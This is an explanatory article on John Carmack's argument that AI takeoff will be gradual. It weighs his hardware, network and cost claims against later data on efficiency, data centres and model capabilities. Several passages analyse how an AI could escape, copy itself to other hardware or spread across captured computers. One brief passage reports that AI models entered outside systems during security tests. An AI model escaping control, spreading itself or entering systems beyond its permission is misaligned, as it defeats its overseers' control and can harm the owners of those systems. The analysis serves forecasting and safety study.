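# John Carmack's case for a gradual AI takeoff

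## What Carmack has said about AI takeoff

John Carmack is an American programmer who works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and do the range of intellectual work a person can. He expects its first recognisable form within a few decades, and quite possibly by 2030, but he does not expect it to suddenly become overwhelmingly powerful.

Carmack made his name in video games with id Software, the studio behind *Doom* and *Quake*, which he co-founded in Texas in 1991. According to *John Carmack's New Holy Grail*, an early 2023 profile in Dallas Innovates, he then spent 2000 to 2013 on Armadillo Aerospace, a small rocket company that did early work on vertical landing and closed when it failed to gain traction. He next served as chief technology officer of Oculus VR, a virtual reality headset maker that Facebook (now Meta) bought for $2 billion in 2014. He moved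 to a consulting role in late 2019 to make time for AI. In 2022 he founded Keen Technologies, an AGI company, raised $20 million for it, and left Meta that December.

### The basic terms

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts hours to months, which leaves people little time to react. It is also called "foom", a word that imitates a sound and that AI researchers were already using in 2008 (Der Spiegel, 2026). A gradual takeoff takes years, and people see and use weaker systems before stronger ones arrive.

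Most people who expect a fast takeoff expect it to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the design or training of AI and each improvement helps produce the next. The editor's introduction to Naam's sceptical essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) describes the belief that this loop will end in a fast takeoff as widespread among AI researchers and entrepreneurs. AI can take over AI development gradually. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, recounts in *When AI builds itself* that its staff at first wrote their own code, then used chatbots for short snippets, and by 2025 and 2026 had agents that could write whole files. Anthropic uses "full" recursive self-improvement to mean systems that build their own successors, and in the summer of 2026 it held that nobody had yet reached that point.

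Carmack refers repeatedly to GPUs and compute in his argument. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the processor used to train and run most large AI models. Engineers first developed GPUs to draw the 3D games that Carmack helped popularize. Compute is the amount of calculation available for training, running or experimenting with AI.

### From the turn to AI to the Fridman interview

Carmack came to AI late and as an outsider. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, published alongside the profile, he recalled that Sam Altman of OpenAI had tried to hire him when Carmack knew only the basics of the field. He asked Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, for a reading list and worked through all of the roughly forty papers he received.

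In 2019, Carmack announced on Facebook that he would work on AGI. A commenter in the forum thread *John Carmack working on AGI* noticed that he had borrowed a term from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist best known for the fast-takeoff scenario. The term describes a kind of wager on a very large payoff and has nothing to do with takeoff, so it shows at most that Carmack had come across some of Yudkowsky's vocabulary. He does not seem to have discussed Yudkowsky's scenario by name.

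Carmack made his one substantial statement on takeoff in August 2022, in a long interview with the podcast host Lex Fridman. Fridman had been talking about whether people should treat AI systems as servants, and Carmack replied that he avoided debates on AI ethics and safety because he thought them premature. He did not think there was "going to be a fast takeoff", so people would have time for those debates once they knew what they were dealing with. When Fridman asked why, Carmack spoke for a few minutes, mostly about hardware. He said that the first AGI will need thousands of GPUs in purpose-built data centres, and that neither the data centres nor the connections between computers would allow it to spread suddenly.

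Carmack called the old idea of an AI that escapes onto the internet and instantly takes over other systems "clearly nonsense". He was less dismissive of people who fear that AI will move too fast for society's slow ways of reaching agreement, and who therefore want to start work early. "And maybe that's true", he said, but added that he would not put his own money into such work yet.

### The forecasts of 2023

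The Dallas Innovates interview, from February 2023, is the best source for Carmack's timeline. He said that three or four years earlier he had put the chance of "clear signs of life" of AGI by 2030 at 50-50, and that after three years of research he had raised it to perhaps 60%. For 2050 he gave a figure of about 95%.

Both of Carmack's estimates in the interview are for the same event, the signs of life, although reports often give the second as his probability of AGI by 2050. He described that event as the appearance of a being, running on computers, that "most people recognize as intelligent and conscious", and said it need not yet have a large economic effect. He was not quite consistent about how able this being would be. He put it "sort of on the same level" as humans, but later in the same conversation he spoke of the equivalent of a toddler, which can learn but cannot multiply. The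 60% is therefore his estimate for a mind somewhere between a small child's and an adult's, and he did not say where in that range the threshold is.

Carmack expected it so soon partly because little seemed to be missing. Recent progress had come from a handful of fairly simple ideas, and he guessed that about half a dozen more would be enough. He also argued that the program for a mind should be short, at a few tens of thousands of lines of code, compared with more than 20 million for a web browser. A person's entire DNA holds less than a gigabyte of information, and he estimated that around 40 megabytes of it specifies the brain. He then compared the brain's 100 trillion or so connections with the roughly 160 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that he attributed to GPT-3, a large language model of 2020. He thought this gap of about 500-fold overstated the difficulty, since brains are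 slow and sloppy and do much that intelligence does not require. The genome comparison is suggestive at best, because a limit on the length of the instructions does not show how long people will need to find them.

Carmack did not directly address takeoff in the interview. He came closest when he described what AGI would be used for. Other people could "wax rhapsodic about the singularity", the supposed point at which machine intelligence transforms everything, but he preferred to imagine "universal remote employees". A customer would order five copies of one artificial worker and ten of another from a cloud service and give them ordinary jobs. He called this the most mundane use possible, though he also expected progress to "accelerate extraordinarily" once artificial beings joined the workforce. This picture is consistent with a gradual takeoff but is not an argument for one. He did not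 discuss what would happen if AI companies used these workers for AI research.

### Later statements and Sutton's departure

In September 2023 Carmack announced a partnership with Richard Sutton, chief scientific adviser at the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) and a founder of reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and error from rewards. Amii's announcement, *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023), gave their goal as a "genuine AI prototype by 2030", including signs of life. Carmack told Snyder (2023), in *AI pioneer Sutton partners with ex-Meta executive to counter industry 'groupthink'*, that Keen was loosely aiming at the general intelligence of a toddler or young child. He cautioned, "We don't even have line of sight." In games, rockets and virtual reality he had been able to see roughly how to reach the goal, but with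 AGI he could say only that there were a number of unsolved problems and that he had reason to think them tractable. Neither Amii's announcement nor Snyder's article mentions takeoff.

Carmack's public remarks in 2025 concern current AI. That year, Microsoft's AI-generated imitation of *Quake II* drew a complaint that such tools insult developers and destroy their jobs. Carmack replied at length, according to Techdirt's *John Carmack*. In the part of the reply that the programmer Willison quotes on his blog, Carmack predicted that AI tools would let the best developers "reach even greater heights" and let smaller teams accomplish more. This prediction is about AI as a tool that people use, so it has no bearing on what happens after AGI.

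His talk at Upper Bound, an AI conference in Alberta, is more revealing. Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) summarises his argument that AI research had grown too comfortable with "turn-based" simulations, in which the world waits while the program thinks. Keen had built a robot that plays a real Atari console through a camera and a mechanical joystick, so the game doesn't wait for the program. The Notes by Lex post *John Carmack is working on game-playing robots* quotes the "reality check" he offered to anyone who thinks AGI in a robot body is just around the corner, which was to ask a dancing humanoid robot to pick up a joystick and learn an obscure video game. The remark is a caution about how close AGI in a robot body was in 2025, and it is compatible with any speed of takeoff afterwards.

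Keen has since lost its best-known researcher, Richard Sutton. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sutton announced on 13 July 2026 that he and his collaborator Khurram Javed had left to found a company called Oak Lab. Sutton praised Carmack and described the new venture as "a slightly different path toward understanding intelligence", but he called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they need fundamentally new ideas. Oak Lab aims to build an agent that keeps learning for as long as it runs and uses only about 20 watts, roughly as much as a human brain. Carmack's case against a fast takeoff starts from the assumption that the first AGI will need a data centre full of GPUs, which would not hold for an AGI that ran on 20 watts.

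### Arrival dates and takeoff speed

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive, called timelines, are separate from forecasts of how fast AI will improve afterwards. One person might expect AGI in 2030 but think AI will need another fifteen years to far exceed human ability, while another might expect AGI in 2080 and the same improvement within two weeks. Carmack's view is close to the first. His dates for AGI were early by the standards of 2023, and he doubts only that what follows will be sudden. The speed of progress towards AGI is therefore not evidence for or against his view of takeoff.

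Carmack's 2030 forecast may not even describe the start of a takeoff, because takeoff begins at roughly human-level ability and the machine he forecasts, with the mind of a toddler, is some way short of that.

Carmack's case for a gradual takeoff depends on hardware being scarce when AGI arrives. In the 2023 interview, he also said he strongly believed that sufficient hardware would be "reasonably commonly available" within a decade. If the missing ideas are found early, hardware will still be scarce, which supports his case. But his own figures allow for the ideas to be found in the 2040s, when data centres around the world may already have enough hardware. The delay he was counting on would then be much shorter.

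### Gaps in the record

Carmack gave his reasons for rejecting a fast takeoff nearly four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and no later statement has come to light in which he repeats, revises or withdraws them. This can fairly be called his stated view, but there is little basis for calling it his considered opinion of the AI systems of 2026.

Carmack's answer to Fridman also leaves out recursive self-improvement. He explains why an AI could not quickly seize or acquire more machines, but doesn't discuss whether it could quickly improve itself on the machines it already has.

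The interview was also unscripted, and the transcript was made by a machine. It does not identify the speakers, and it turns the physicist Bohr into "Boers". The general sense is clear enough, but no argument should depend on the exact wording of a single phrase.

Carmack also gave no probability for a fast takeoff and no length for a gradual one, though he is usually willing to give odds, such as 60% for 2030, 95% for 2050, and "a couple percent" for his own chance of making the breakthrough. He plainly ruled out an instant takeover, and the years needed to build a data centre would seem to rule out a takeoff of a few weeks. It is unclear from what he said whether he would have called a two-year takeoff fast or gradual.

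## Why he thinks hardware and networks prevent a sudden takeoff

Carmack's argument starts from his claim that the first AGI will need thousands of GPUs. Nobody can rent hundreds of clusters of that size at short notice, and new data centres take years to build. An AGI that gained access to other computers could not simply move to them, because engineers will have fitted its software to one type of chip and one way of linking those chips. It also could not take over those computers instantly, because network connections open at a limited rate.

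### Thousands of GPUs

Carmack based his figure on a comparison with the brain, which he made again in 2023. He expected an AGI to need fewer parameters than the brain has connections, because programs already imitate some of the brain's sensory processing with far fewer. He still estimated that running an AI at human level would take thousands of GPUs. He presented this as a guess, and said that everyone was guessing about how much compute AGI would take.

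Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), a newsletter on how quickly AI could produce new physical technologies, suggests as one starting point an AI that can replace a remote worker and runs on a single H100, an Nvidia GPU. This is an assumption for a thought experiment, not a measurement, but it is thousands of times lower than Carmack's guess.

Even if Carmack is right about the first AGI, later ones should need less hardware. The central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) is that better methods reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability about sixfold a year. The paper combined the scores of 179 AI models on 38 tests into one scale of ability. It then used three families of Llama models, each family trained with a single recipe, to estimate how much ability extra compute adds when methods stay the same,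 and attributed the remaining improvement to better methods.

As a rough illustration, suppose that an AGI needs 4,000 GPUs when it first appears. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, an equally capable one would need about 670 after one year, 110 after two and 19 after three. But Ho and colleagues estimated the compute needed to train a model, whereas Carmack was talking about the GPUs needed to run one, and the two may not fall at the same rate. Their estimates also ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, so the figure after one year could be anywhere between 4,000 and 80.

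Running AI has also become more efficient. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the recent fall in energy per AI task at tenfold or more a year, from better chips and software combined. People have used part of that saving for harder tasks. Generating video or working through a problem in many steps can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text reply. A company with the first AGI might likewise use its efficiency gains to run a more capable successor.

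Efficiency therefore matters for takeoff even if the first AGI never leaves its data centre. Ho and colleagues found that the leading models gained about 0.55 points a year on their scale, roughly the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They estimated that better methods would add about 0.3 points a year without any increase in training compute. On those central estimates, freezing training compute would slow progress by a little under half. The actual slowdown would probably be larger, because researchers also need compute to discover better methods, but progress would not stop.

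### Renting clusters and building data centres

In 2022, Carmack pointed out how hard it was to get even a thousand GPUs from a cloud service. This part of his argument is much weaker now. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI data centres through satellite images and permits, expresses their computing capacity as an equivalent number of H100 GPUs. The largest site had 80,000 in August 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026, with the record doubling about every seven months. 760,000 GPUs would be enough for 190 clusters of 4,000. If the first AGI needs only thousands of GPUs, the company that builds it may be able to run more than a hundred copies immediately if it sets other work aside.

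Carmack's point would be much stronger if the first AGI took up most of the largest data centre of its day, because there would be nowhere to run a second copy. That could happen, since AI companies tend to use whatever compute they can get, but it would be a different claim from the one he made.

He was more accurate about how long data centres take to build. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Colossus 2 in Memphis was expected to be the fastest. It was aiming to reach one gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear power plant, within 12 months, according to Quartz (2026). But Epoch AI counts from when land clearing or construction becomes visible, which leaves out any earlier wait for permits, equipment and power. Power is now often the slowest part, as Lovely (2026) notes in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data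 Center?*. The table combines her figures with those in GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) and the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026).

| What a company needs | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A very large AI data centre, from construction to operation | Just over 1 year to 3.6 years | GlobeSt |
| The shell of an ordinary US data centre | 18 to 24 months | Lovely |
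| A new chip factory | About 2 years | IEA |
| Electrical transformers | 2 to 3 years | IEA |
| Power for a US data centre | 4 years on average | Lovely |
| Gas turbines for on-site power | About 5 years | IEA |
| A grid connection, in many places | Up to 5 to 10 years | IEA |

These waits apply only to hardware that a company orders after AGI appears, and by 2026 a great deal of hardware was already on the way. According to Epoch AI, capacity at Meta's Prometheus site rose from the equivalent of 92,000 H100s in October 2025 to 760,000 by the end of May 2026. If the first AGI had appeared there that October, Meta would have had eight times as much hardware in under eight months without starting a new project.

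The industry as a whole could not speed up so easily. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and the IEA cites estimates that factories can make enough of it for at most 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year through 2027. Electricity grids are also under strain. In Texas, requests to connect large users, mostly data centres, rose from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to more than 230 in January 2026, far above the state's record demand of 85 gigawatts. Developers will not build all of those projects. In its 2025 report on AI, the IEA estimated that grid constraints could delay about a fifth of the data-centre capacity planned worldwide by 2030, leaving most of the expansion on schedule.

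Data centres are also expensive, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. An AI acting against its owner's wishes could hardly buy a data centre that size unnoticed. Carmack's argument is therefore strong if an AI tries to expand alone, but weaker if a company wants its AI to expand and has been buying hardware for years.

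### Hotz on supply chains

The programmer George Hotz has made a fuller version of the argument from physical delay. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot 2026), he says he once believed in Yudkowsky's fast takeoff but changed his mind after trying to make things. His company, comma, sells a device about as complex as a mobile phone. He was responding to *AI 2040*, a scenario that includes data centres in the ocean, and he objected that it is easy to generate a picture of one, but building one depends on supply chains. Suppliers send the wrong part, components miss their specification or fail after 20 minutes, and chips warp in the soldering oven.

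Hotz grants that people can manage all of these problems, but he argues that human slowness usually isn't what causes the delay. Shipping from China takes three weeks however intelligent the customer is. A chip takes three months to make, in a factory where people already do so little that replacing them with a superintelligence would save almost no time.

This is a better argument than Carmack's remark about badly wired networks, since more capable engineers might have wired them correctly the first time. But an AI company that waited three months for each batch of chips could still go through several batches in a year, and many people would call a year-long takeoff fast. The delays Hotz describes also affect only physical goods, so they would not slow an AI that improved its software on chips it already had.

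Epoch AI's newsletter makes a similar distinction. It describes very rapid improvement as plausible once AI does all AI research, and says the known bottlenecks aren't clearly strong enough to prevent it. It expresses much less confidence about how soon such AI could produce specific physical technologies, and says too few people have tried to find out. Damon Binder tried by designing a simple solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour, and calculated that it could double in size within weeks. If he is right, the delays Hotz describes apply to today's factories and might not last. They would still slow the start of a takeoff, because somebody would first have to build the robots.

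### Moving an AGI to other hardware

Carmack expected engineers to design the first AGI around a particular chip and interconnect, the high-speed wiring through which chips exchange data, so he thought it would have few places to run even with access to every computer in the world. He thought a human thief would face the same problem. The thief might take the program on a thumb drive but would still need to build the right data centre and train the AI.

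AI systems already seem less tied to one place than Carmack's argument suggests, at least with their owners' help. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user of data centres owned by Amazon, SpaceXAI and Fluidstack. Adapting software to unfamiliar equipment takes skilled engineers. A full AGI could do this intellectual work, though the toddler-like AI that Carmack expected to see first could not.

One commenter on the interview raised a more basic objection, that an AGI would not need to copy itself. It could instead write or train a different system designed for the available hardware. The commenter accepted that the first AGI probably could not do this if AI improves smoothly. But Carmack expects AGI to come from a handful of missing ideas, and the commenter found that hard to reconcile with smooth progress, since a single idea might bring a large jump in ability.

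Nothing Carmack told Fridman answers this objection, but the objection concerns only portability. Training a capable new system takes a lot of compute, so an AGI that chose this route would still need access to enough hardware for long enough to complete the training.

### A million phones

Fridman then asked whether an AI would need a data centre if its code could spread across GPUs in billions of phones and, eventually, refrigerators. Carmack replied that, since the earliest supercomputers, adding raw computing power had been easy compared with supplying enough memory and bandwidth (the rate at which data can move).

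Processors, memory and wiring have to stay in balance. To produce any output, a processor must fetch the neural network's parameters from memory and multiply them by the incoming data. When a network is too large for one GPU's memory, engineers divide it among many GPUs, which must pass intermediate results to one another at every step. If processors become faster but memory and wiring do not, the processors spend the extra time waiting. Carmack also cited the time spent fetching parameters to explain why one cluster might run 128 AGIs at once, because a GPU that has fetched a parameter can use it in calculations for many AGIs with little further delay.

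The AI industry has since run into the same constraint. According to the IEA, moving data and reading memory account for a growing share of the energy AI systems use, especially in large training clusters. Leading GPU systems had less than 150 gigabytes of memory in 2023 and should have more than 1,000 by 2027. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026.

Carmack applied this to an AGI running on a million phones instead of a thousand GPUs. Together, the phones might have enough processing power, but they would have to exchange intermediate results over mobile connections instead of the short, fast links inside a data centre. He guessed that the AGI might therefore run at a thousandth of the speed. One day of thought would then take about 2.7 years, so the AGI could hardly take anyone by surprise.

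The factor of a thousand was as much a figure of speech as an estimate, but the reasoning behind it is sound for a single mind spread across many phones. It does not apply to an AI small enough to run on one phone, which would not need to exchange intermediate results with other devices. A million small AIs could also divide up a job with largely independent parts, such as searching a million programs for security flaws. Efficiency gains would make both more likely over time.

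### Limits on network connections

Carmack's last claim is about the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which most computers on the internet use to connect and exchange data. Two computers must trade several short messages before any data can flow, and each can handle a limited number of connections at once. Even an AI with perfect hacking ability would have to open those connections, so Carmack concluded that it could not take over the world's computers instantly.

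Carmack is right that a takeover could not be instant, but the limit on each machine's connections matters less over longer periods, because an intruder can use each computer it captures to attack others. If every captured computer captured one more each minute, an intruder starting from a single machine would hold about a million after 20 minutes. The real figure would depend on how many computers shared a weakness and how quickly people responded, but the limit on each machine's connections does not rule out a takeover that takes hours.

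Anthropic, Google and Meta all acknowledged in 2026 that their AI models had entered outside computer systems during security tests. This makes the hacking part of the old escape story harder to dismiss. But breaking into a computer is much easier than running a large AI on it, so these incidents are not evidence for an instant takeover. An AGI spread across a million captured office computers would be slow, like one spread across phones, because ordinary internet connections would link the machines. An AI that stayed in its own data centre could still use the captured computers to steal data or shut down services, and Carmack's argument doesn't rule that out.

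## Why he expects many early AGIs of limited ability

Carmack expects the first AGI to be a slow learner that people have to teach, and so expensive that few can afford to use it. He said most of this in the Fridman interview before Fridman asked him about takeoff. He did not present it as an argument against a fast takeoff, but it helps explain why he found one hard to imagine.

### From animal to toddler

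Carmack says the first signs of AGI will look like animal behaviour. He thinks animal intelligence is closer to human intelligence than many people like to believe. The gap looks wider than it is, he says, because of culture and because animals and people take in information and respond in different ways. He had suggested to Elon Musk that Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, give its test pig a human voice box and let it start learning words.

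That belief doesn't clearly favour a gradual takeoff. If a pig's mind is most of the way to a person's, engineers who can build a mind like a pig's might soon be able to build one like a person's.

The next stage is what Carmack calls signs of life. His example is a toddler with serious learning difficulties who can still enjoy a favourite TV show or video game and learn in a recognisably human way. He thought the AI of 2022 was nowhere near this. DeepMind's Gato model could play many Atari games, but it had learned them by copying other programs, each trained with a reward written for its own game. What Carmack calls a being keeps learning throughout its life, whatever the task.

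Once such a learner exists, Carmack would bring in "an army of engineers", along with cognitive scientists and specialists in child development. Unlike schoolteachers, they could save the AI's state before a lesson and restore it if the lesson did harm. They could also give different lessons to two identical copies, keep the one that learned more, and so find a "golden path" through the curriculum. He considered the rest "a done deal".

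He did not say how long the teaching would take. A human childhood suggests many years, and he wanted an AI that could talk with people in real time. But he said that with spare computing power, the AI could run faster. At ten times normal speed, 18 years of experience would take less than two, although lessons with human teachers could not go that fast. Engineers could copy the AI once it was educated, so the teaching would delay the first capable AGI much more than later ones.

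### The curriculum as a limit on theft

When Carmack explained his doubts about a fast takeoff, he also said that the thief with the thumb drive would need more than a data centre to make the AI valuable. The thief would also need "the right kind of life experience curriculum". The code specifies how a network learns, but its knowledge is stored in its parameters, so someone who stole only the code would have the equivalent of a newborn.

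This would slow down a rival who obtained the secret of AGI, but not one who also stole the parameters. At two bytes each, the 160 billion parameters that Carmack attributed to GPT-3 would take up 320 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. An AGI would probably need more storage, but a thief who copied its parameters would also get everything it had learned.

### 128 minds at $1,000 an hour

Carmack guessed that the thousands of GPUs needed for a human-level AGI might run "a clan of 128" at the same time. As in his point about memory and bandwidth, this works because the minds share each reading of the parameters. Suppose a chip takes 128 times as long to read a parameter as to use it in one mind's calculation. A chip that runs one mind will spend nearly all its time waiting for memory. With 128 minds, it can use each parameter 128 times while it fetches the next, so it does 128 times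 as much useful work in about the same time. Beyond 128, each extra mind slows down the others.

He added the condition that the network be reasonably dense, meaning that each step of thought uses most of the parameters. If different minds needed different parts of the network, they would share fewer readings of the parameters.

Lifelong learning creates a further difficulty, because minds can share readings only while they have the same parameters. If Frank and Amy each changed their parameters as they learned their jobs, the chip would have to read two networks instead of one. Carmack allowed for all 128 to learn together, which would preserve the saving but make them more like one mind in 128 conversations than 128 separate people. Engineers might avoid this problem by keeping each worker's memories outside the shared network.

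He thought AGI might start at $1,000 an hour, which would restrict it to businesses with an important decision to make. He was "completely confident" that cost performance would then improve another thousandfold within a couple of decades, through better chip packaging and design choices. At $1 an hour, he said, he might want an "entourage" of AIs to follow him around and help with anything.

A thousandfold fall is about ten halvings, so over 20 years the price would halve about every two years. It would fall to about $32 an hour after ten years, so for most of the first decade an AGI would cost more than many of the people it might replace.

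Carmack did not make clear whether the $1,000 an hour would pay for one mind or all 128. If it paid for all of them, each would cost less than $8 an hour from the start, and reserving them for strategic decisions would make little sense, so he probably meant the price of one mind. At that price, running all 128 day and night for a year would cost about $1.1 billion. Most customers would not pay that much, but a company that can spend tens of billions on a data centre could afford it if the AGIs were useful in its own research.

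Carmack expects customers to hire these minds as remote employees, an idea he repeated in 2023. He told Fridman that "five Frank 1As" might join a team for the day and attend its Zoom meetings. In the Dallas Innovates interview, he added that someone who wanted to make a film or a comic book could order the whole team for it. These workers would add to the supply of human-level labour, but he gave no reason why later ones should stay at that level.

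### Virtual worlds and the Atari robot

Carmack told Fridman that AGI does not need a physical body. He said a simulated world can provide much of the value of the real one, and he called training in real time with physical objects "an enormous handicap". His years of building rockets taught him how often mechanical parts fail. He would "almost write off" any competitor who made a physical body central to reaching AGI, though he expected humanoid bodies to be very valuable once AGI existed.

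Keen later built a robot that plays Atari games. Keen Technologies' *UpperBound 25 talk notes*, which Carmack wrote for his 2025 talk in Alberta, present it as a test of learning programs that had succeeded in simulation. The slides, Keen Technologies' *Research Directions*, call it "kind of a stunt". Unlike a simulation, a real game does not pause for the program, and it adds a delay before each move takes effect.

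In the version Carmack described, a gaming laptop ran the learning program on images from the camera, and three small motors moved the joystick. Older and simpler learning methods worked fairly well despite the delay. Many of the methods that did best in simulation did badly here, because they predicted the game as if each move took effect immediately. Surprisingly, the hardest part was getting the computer to read the score, which the program needed as its reward. Motors and joysticks also wore out. Still, the program learned reasonably well within a few hours, and human-level play is feasible, according to the slides.

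Javed, Modayil and colleagues, including Carmack and Sutton, describe an improved version in *Physical Atari* (2026). They replaced the console with a small computer that displays the reward as a pattern the camera can read easily, and the whole system cost less than $1,000. The system's response time was about 165 milliseconds, similar to a person's. The program practised each of six games in at least four runs of five and a half hours. It improved at all six, and nobody had to step in during the nearly 145 hours of runs.

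The team then transferred what the program had learned to a second robot of the same design, where it played all six games worse. In *Pong* it moved the paddle the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. In the two games where the team let it keep learning on the new robot, its play improved. The result fits Carmack's earlier complaint about physical hardware, where no two machines are quite alike. He did not offer the experiment as evidence about takeoff, and it has little bearing on how easily engineers could copy an AI that works only through a computer.

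His remarks on memory matter more for the toddler stage. According to the talk notes, a program that learns one game and then spends millions of steps on others will play the first almost at random when it returns. It relearns the game faster than before, but Carmack called the loss "unacceptable". A program that has spent weeks mastering dozens of games should also pick up the next one quickly, but even the best still "plays like an idiot" at first. A curriculum works only if the program remembers the early lessons and can build on them, and in 2025 Keen was still looking for a program that could do both.

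### The AI of 2026

Carmack expected a learner that at first knew very little, but the leading AI models of 2026 acquired their abilities in almost the opposite order. Large language models start with an enormous amount of knowledge, which they absorb from text all mixed together. Carmack calls this the "blender" approach. In his notes, he describes the result as a system that can "know everything without learning anything".

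*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested how far such knowledge goes, using 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics. Each answer is easy to check but hard to guess, and a world expert in the right specialty could solve a typical problem in a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and code execution, got 98% right at an average cost of under $3 per problem. For a problem that would take the expert eight hours, that is less than 40 cents per hour of expert work.

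Without the web, Astra still scored 92%, which suggests that it had memorised much of the literature. The team doubts that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems. This performance is far beyond a toddler's ability, but the problems cover only part of a physicist's work. They call for known techniques, and Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist must also construct theories, ask the right questions and turn them into calculations. When they wrote, AI agents working alone had solved important open problems in mathematics but had made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

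Ability also varies within mathematics. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave five models one attempt at each of 68 open conjectures, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of Astra resolved two, and the other models resolved none. No mathematician had settled these conjectures either, so a 3% success rate is little evidence of limited ability by human standards.

The organisation METR measures an AI model's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. The tasks are largely in software. Most of the original ones took people eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* explains that it needed longer ones as models improved. In November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public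 models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. It estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from earlier in the year, had found the same pace and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November.

If that pace continued for another year, the horizon would reach 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. As Carmack expected, people are seeing and using weaker systems before stronger ones arrive, but the improvements are coming quickly.

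His prices look far too high for today's models. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test of AI agents on physics research from start to finish, lists the average time and cost per task for several OpenAI models. Dividing the cost by the time gives a rough hourly price.

| Model | Average time per task | Average cost per task | Approximate price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 1.73 hours | $26.91 | $16 |
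| GPT-6 Sol | 1.08 hours | $6.38 | $6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.79 hours | $5.33 | $3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (max) | 1.04 hours | $0.68 | $0.65 |

For $1,000 an hour, a customer could run more than 60 copies of the most expensive model in the table. The cheapest already costs less than the $1 an hour that Carmack expected after a couple of decades. None of these models is an AGI in his sense, and a model that learned all the time might cost much more to run. But a company that added lifelong learning to a model like these would have little reason to expect a price close to $1,000 an hour.

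Such a company could also skip most of the basic teaching. Carmack's toddler has to learn to speak and multiply before it can do a job, but a 2026 model that gained the ability to learn from experience would already know physics and programming. Carmack counted on a long, visible period of learning between the first signs of life and a useful worker, and on this route that period might almost disappear.

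### Whether safety work can wait

Because he expected a gradual takeoff, Carmack told Fridman that serious discussion of AI safety and ethics should start when the toddler-level AI exists, "but probably not before then". It is hard to make something safe without knowing what it will be. One reader of the interview went further in a forum discussion, arguing that if Carmack succeeded in raising a child-level AGI in virtual reality, safety researchers should drop most of their existing work and study how to make that kind of AI safe.

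Another commenter thought Carmack was overconfident about how easy the problem would be to solve once people could see it. Carmack seemed to have ordinary engineering in mind, where a team examines a fault and fixes it. But every system that engineers have made safe so far has been narrow, with abilities that did not carry over to new situations. They have never had to give a general intelligence exactly the goal they intended. If working out how to do that takes decades, a takeoff of several years would be too short, and waiting for a toddler-level AGI would waste some of that time.

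Carmack's remarks partly support this objection. He told Fridman that "we will be in control of the reward signals", but he also said that an AGI would need some master reward above the rewards for particular tasks, and that working out this reward might be one of the half-dozen missing insights. In that case, engineers could not build the toddler without deciding what the AI fundamentally wants. They would be making one of the most important safety decisions before the date he set for starting the discussion.

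Taken literally, his condition has probably not been met. In the 2025 talk notes, he wrote that no system could yet do fundamental things that cats and dogs do. He also suggested testing whether a language model could carefully learn to perform well in an environment unlike anything in its training. He thought even a "grotesquely inefficient" success would be important. *TheoPhysEval* cannot settle the matter, because it set separate problems and did not measure improvement with practice.

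But Carmack wanted to wait because people would later "know the shape of what we're debating". By late 2026 they knew a good deal about it, because researchers could study models that did days of skilled work and had entered outside computer systems in several security tests. Those models could cause harm without learning the way a toddler does, so signs of life are a poor test of when to start working on their safety.

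## How his view compares with Yudkowsky's fast takeoff

Carmack's answer to Fridman is about an AI that tries to copy itself or spread to other machines. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI does not need to do either at first, because it becomes dangerous by getting better at AI research in the data centre where it already runs.

### Yudkowsky's argument

The idea predates Yudkowsky. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and predicted that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind" (quoted in Salvaggio, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

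Good assumed that the improvements would continue. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky treats this as the main open question, and the answer depends on how much ability each round of improvement adds.

Yudkowsky saw human evolution as evidence of high returns. Brains grew three- or fourfold over a few million years, and natural selection did not take longer to find each further gain. He also asked whether researchers who thought a million times faster than people would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of computers. He did not claim to have measured the returns, and he proposed that each side write down formal models that historical evidence could prove wrong.

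Yudkowsky debated the speed of takeoff in 2021 with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected a gradual one. Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Yudkowsky doubted that the four-year doubling would come first, partly because he expected regulation to keep AI out of many industries until very late.

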